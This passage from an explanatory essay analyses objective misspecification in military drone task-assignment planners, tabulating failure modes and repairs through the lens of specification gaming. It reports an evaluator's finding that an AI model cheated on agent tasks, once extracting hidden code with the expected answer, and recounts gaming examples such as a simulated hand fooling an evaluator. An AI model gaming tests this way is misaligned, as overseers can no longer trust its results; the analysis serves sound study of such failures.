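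Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) conclude in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under the conditions they set out, a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective based on outcomes tends towards catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount gives good results. They also say that most known examples are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Vehicle planners resemble these ordinary examples because they can choose only among assignments that their designers allowed. However, a misdirected strike is not benign, even if the formula that caused it is easy to correct.

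### Three objections to calling it specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. Massing under a linear score fits their definition, as do the forbidden strike tasks that Clare's operators repeatedly had to refuse.

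Starvation is harder to classify, because "low priority" may mean that a task can be neglected in this way. Vehicles are scarce, and the commander has indicated which tasks she can most easily do without. In Clare's experiment, the designers deliberately let area coverage displace tracking. A commander who wants some minimum amount of patrolling can ask for it.

On the other hand, people often use "low priority" to mean "later", not "never". An office worker will do low-priority filing on a quiet afternoon, but a planner with a steady stream of more valuable tasks never reaches the low-priority one. A commander who gives a task a weight of 1 can't tell from the weight that this will happen. She could make her intent clear by stating beforehand how long the task may wait. If it may wait indefinitely, starvation is consistent with her orders. If it may wait only a week, the specification lacked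 a deadline, and neglect beyond a week fits the definition of gaming.

Another objection is that an exact solver follows its instructions and doesn't search for loopholes. It compares the plans its designers allowed and returns the one with the highest total. Krakovna and colleagues describe an example of specification gaming in which a simulated hand hovered between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to a human evaluator to be grasping it. None of the vehicle planners discussed here deceived anyone or altered its own score.

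However, the definition doesn't require any intention to cheat. The robot arm had no concept of stacking either, and flipping the block earned the reward. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the research as finding that the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy and doesn't depend on the optimiser's intent. The objection is better as an argument about repairs, because an engineer can read a planner's formula and calculate the weight at which the patrol gets a vehicle, but can't inspect a trained model's behaviour as directly.

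The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software, and that in one task the model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks of about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

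Churning may not belong under either label. Alighanbari compared a planner that replans constantly to a fast feedback controller, and control engineers have long dealt with noisy measurements, for instance by giving a thermostat different on and off temperatures so that it doesn't switch constantly. The online commentary also questions whether Goodhart's original law covered the regressional variant, since including it makes the definition very broad. Sensor noise was present before any optimisation, so no reliable relationship has collapsed.

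But noise in the target values would do little harm if the drone could change targets instantly. The harm also requires a score that ignores the work lost in switching, an omission like that of the relay. It therefore makes sense to treat the churning as a control problem that an incomplete objective makes worse. The battery trouble in the flight tests came instead from a wrong prediction, which no choice of task values would have corrected.

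### The cases and their repairs compared

| Case | Missing or wrong term | Visible sign | Repair | Risk of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massing | Falling gain from each extra weapon | Weapons pile up on one target while others get none | Score with diminishing returns, or a cap | A wrong hit probability misleads the planner, and a low cap leaves weapons idle |
| Starvation | Deadline, or rising cost of delay | The same task goes unserved in plan after plan | Ageing or a floor | In an overload, ageing can starve urgent tasks, and floors can conflict |
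| Unflown relays | What a relay adds to another vehicle's task | Vehicles stay near the base, or video never arrives | Relay tasks with their own value | Too high a value draws vehicles from the tasks that need relays |
| Search displacing tracking | Minimum amount of tracking, or the current order of priorities | Known targets go untracked | Weights that the operator can change | The operator may change them late, and can't add a missing goal |
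| Churning | Work lost in switching, or a wrong battery model | Many reassignments and few finished jobs | Minimum gain, bonus for keeping a task, or fixed recharging threshold | Vehicles respond slowly to real changes, or return early |
| Strike points | Useful work without video, and whether a hit did new damage | Disputed claims and strikes on disabled vehicles | New point values and rewards for more tasks | Crews neglect other targets, and each new task needs its own proof |

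Some of these signs don't appear in the planner's own total. A massed plan gets an excellent score, and so does each plan in a sequence that starves the culvert, so an observer has to track other quantities, such as the longest wait or the number of jobs finished. These signs can also appear when there is no failure, for example when weapons rarely hit or events move fast.

### Why each added term is itself a proxy

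Every repair in the table uses a number as a proxy for something harder to measure. Ageing uses waiting time as a proxy for need, a minimum gain stands in for the flying that a switch would waste, and the value of a relay task stands in for what the relay adds to the mission. Even the correct model for massing needs an estimated hit probability.

A planner maximises these added terms along with the original ones. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which designers rewarded an agent for hitting green blocks along the course, to help it learn to finish the race. The agent went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. A bonus for keeping a task could go wrong similarly. Suppose a drone on a 10-point task earns 2 bonus points at every update until it finishes. A planner that considers only the next plan can't exploit this, but one that adds up the score over a whole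 mission could leave the task unfinished for six extra updates and earn 12 points, more than the task is worth.

Adding more conditions doesn't guarantee success either. To describe the stacked blocks properly, Krakovna and colleagues would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the blue block's top face. They warn that it is easy to miss a condition like these.

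A new proxy can still be much better than the old one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine has to keep every omitted attribute at its current level, a suitable objective for the others brings only real improvements. A floor is a rough version of this rule. It also has an advantage over a larger weight, because the planner gains nothing by exceeding the floor. But if the floor only counts vehicles, the planner may well meet it with the least useful one, such as a drone with a broken camera sent on patrol.

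Their other remedy is for the person to keep revising the objective, each time including the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources each one requires. They prove that this helps if the machine wastes no resources and the world changes only a little between revisions. Clare's operators and Ukraine's officials did something similar when they adjusted weights and point values.

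The guarantee doesn't carry over to most vehicle planners, because a small change in a weight can switch a whole vehicle to another task. If operators can compare the new plan with the old one before accepting it, as in Clare's test bed, they can at least revise the weights again before any vehicle moves.
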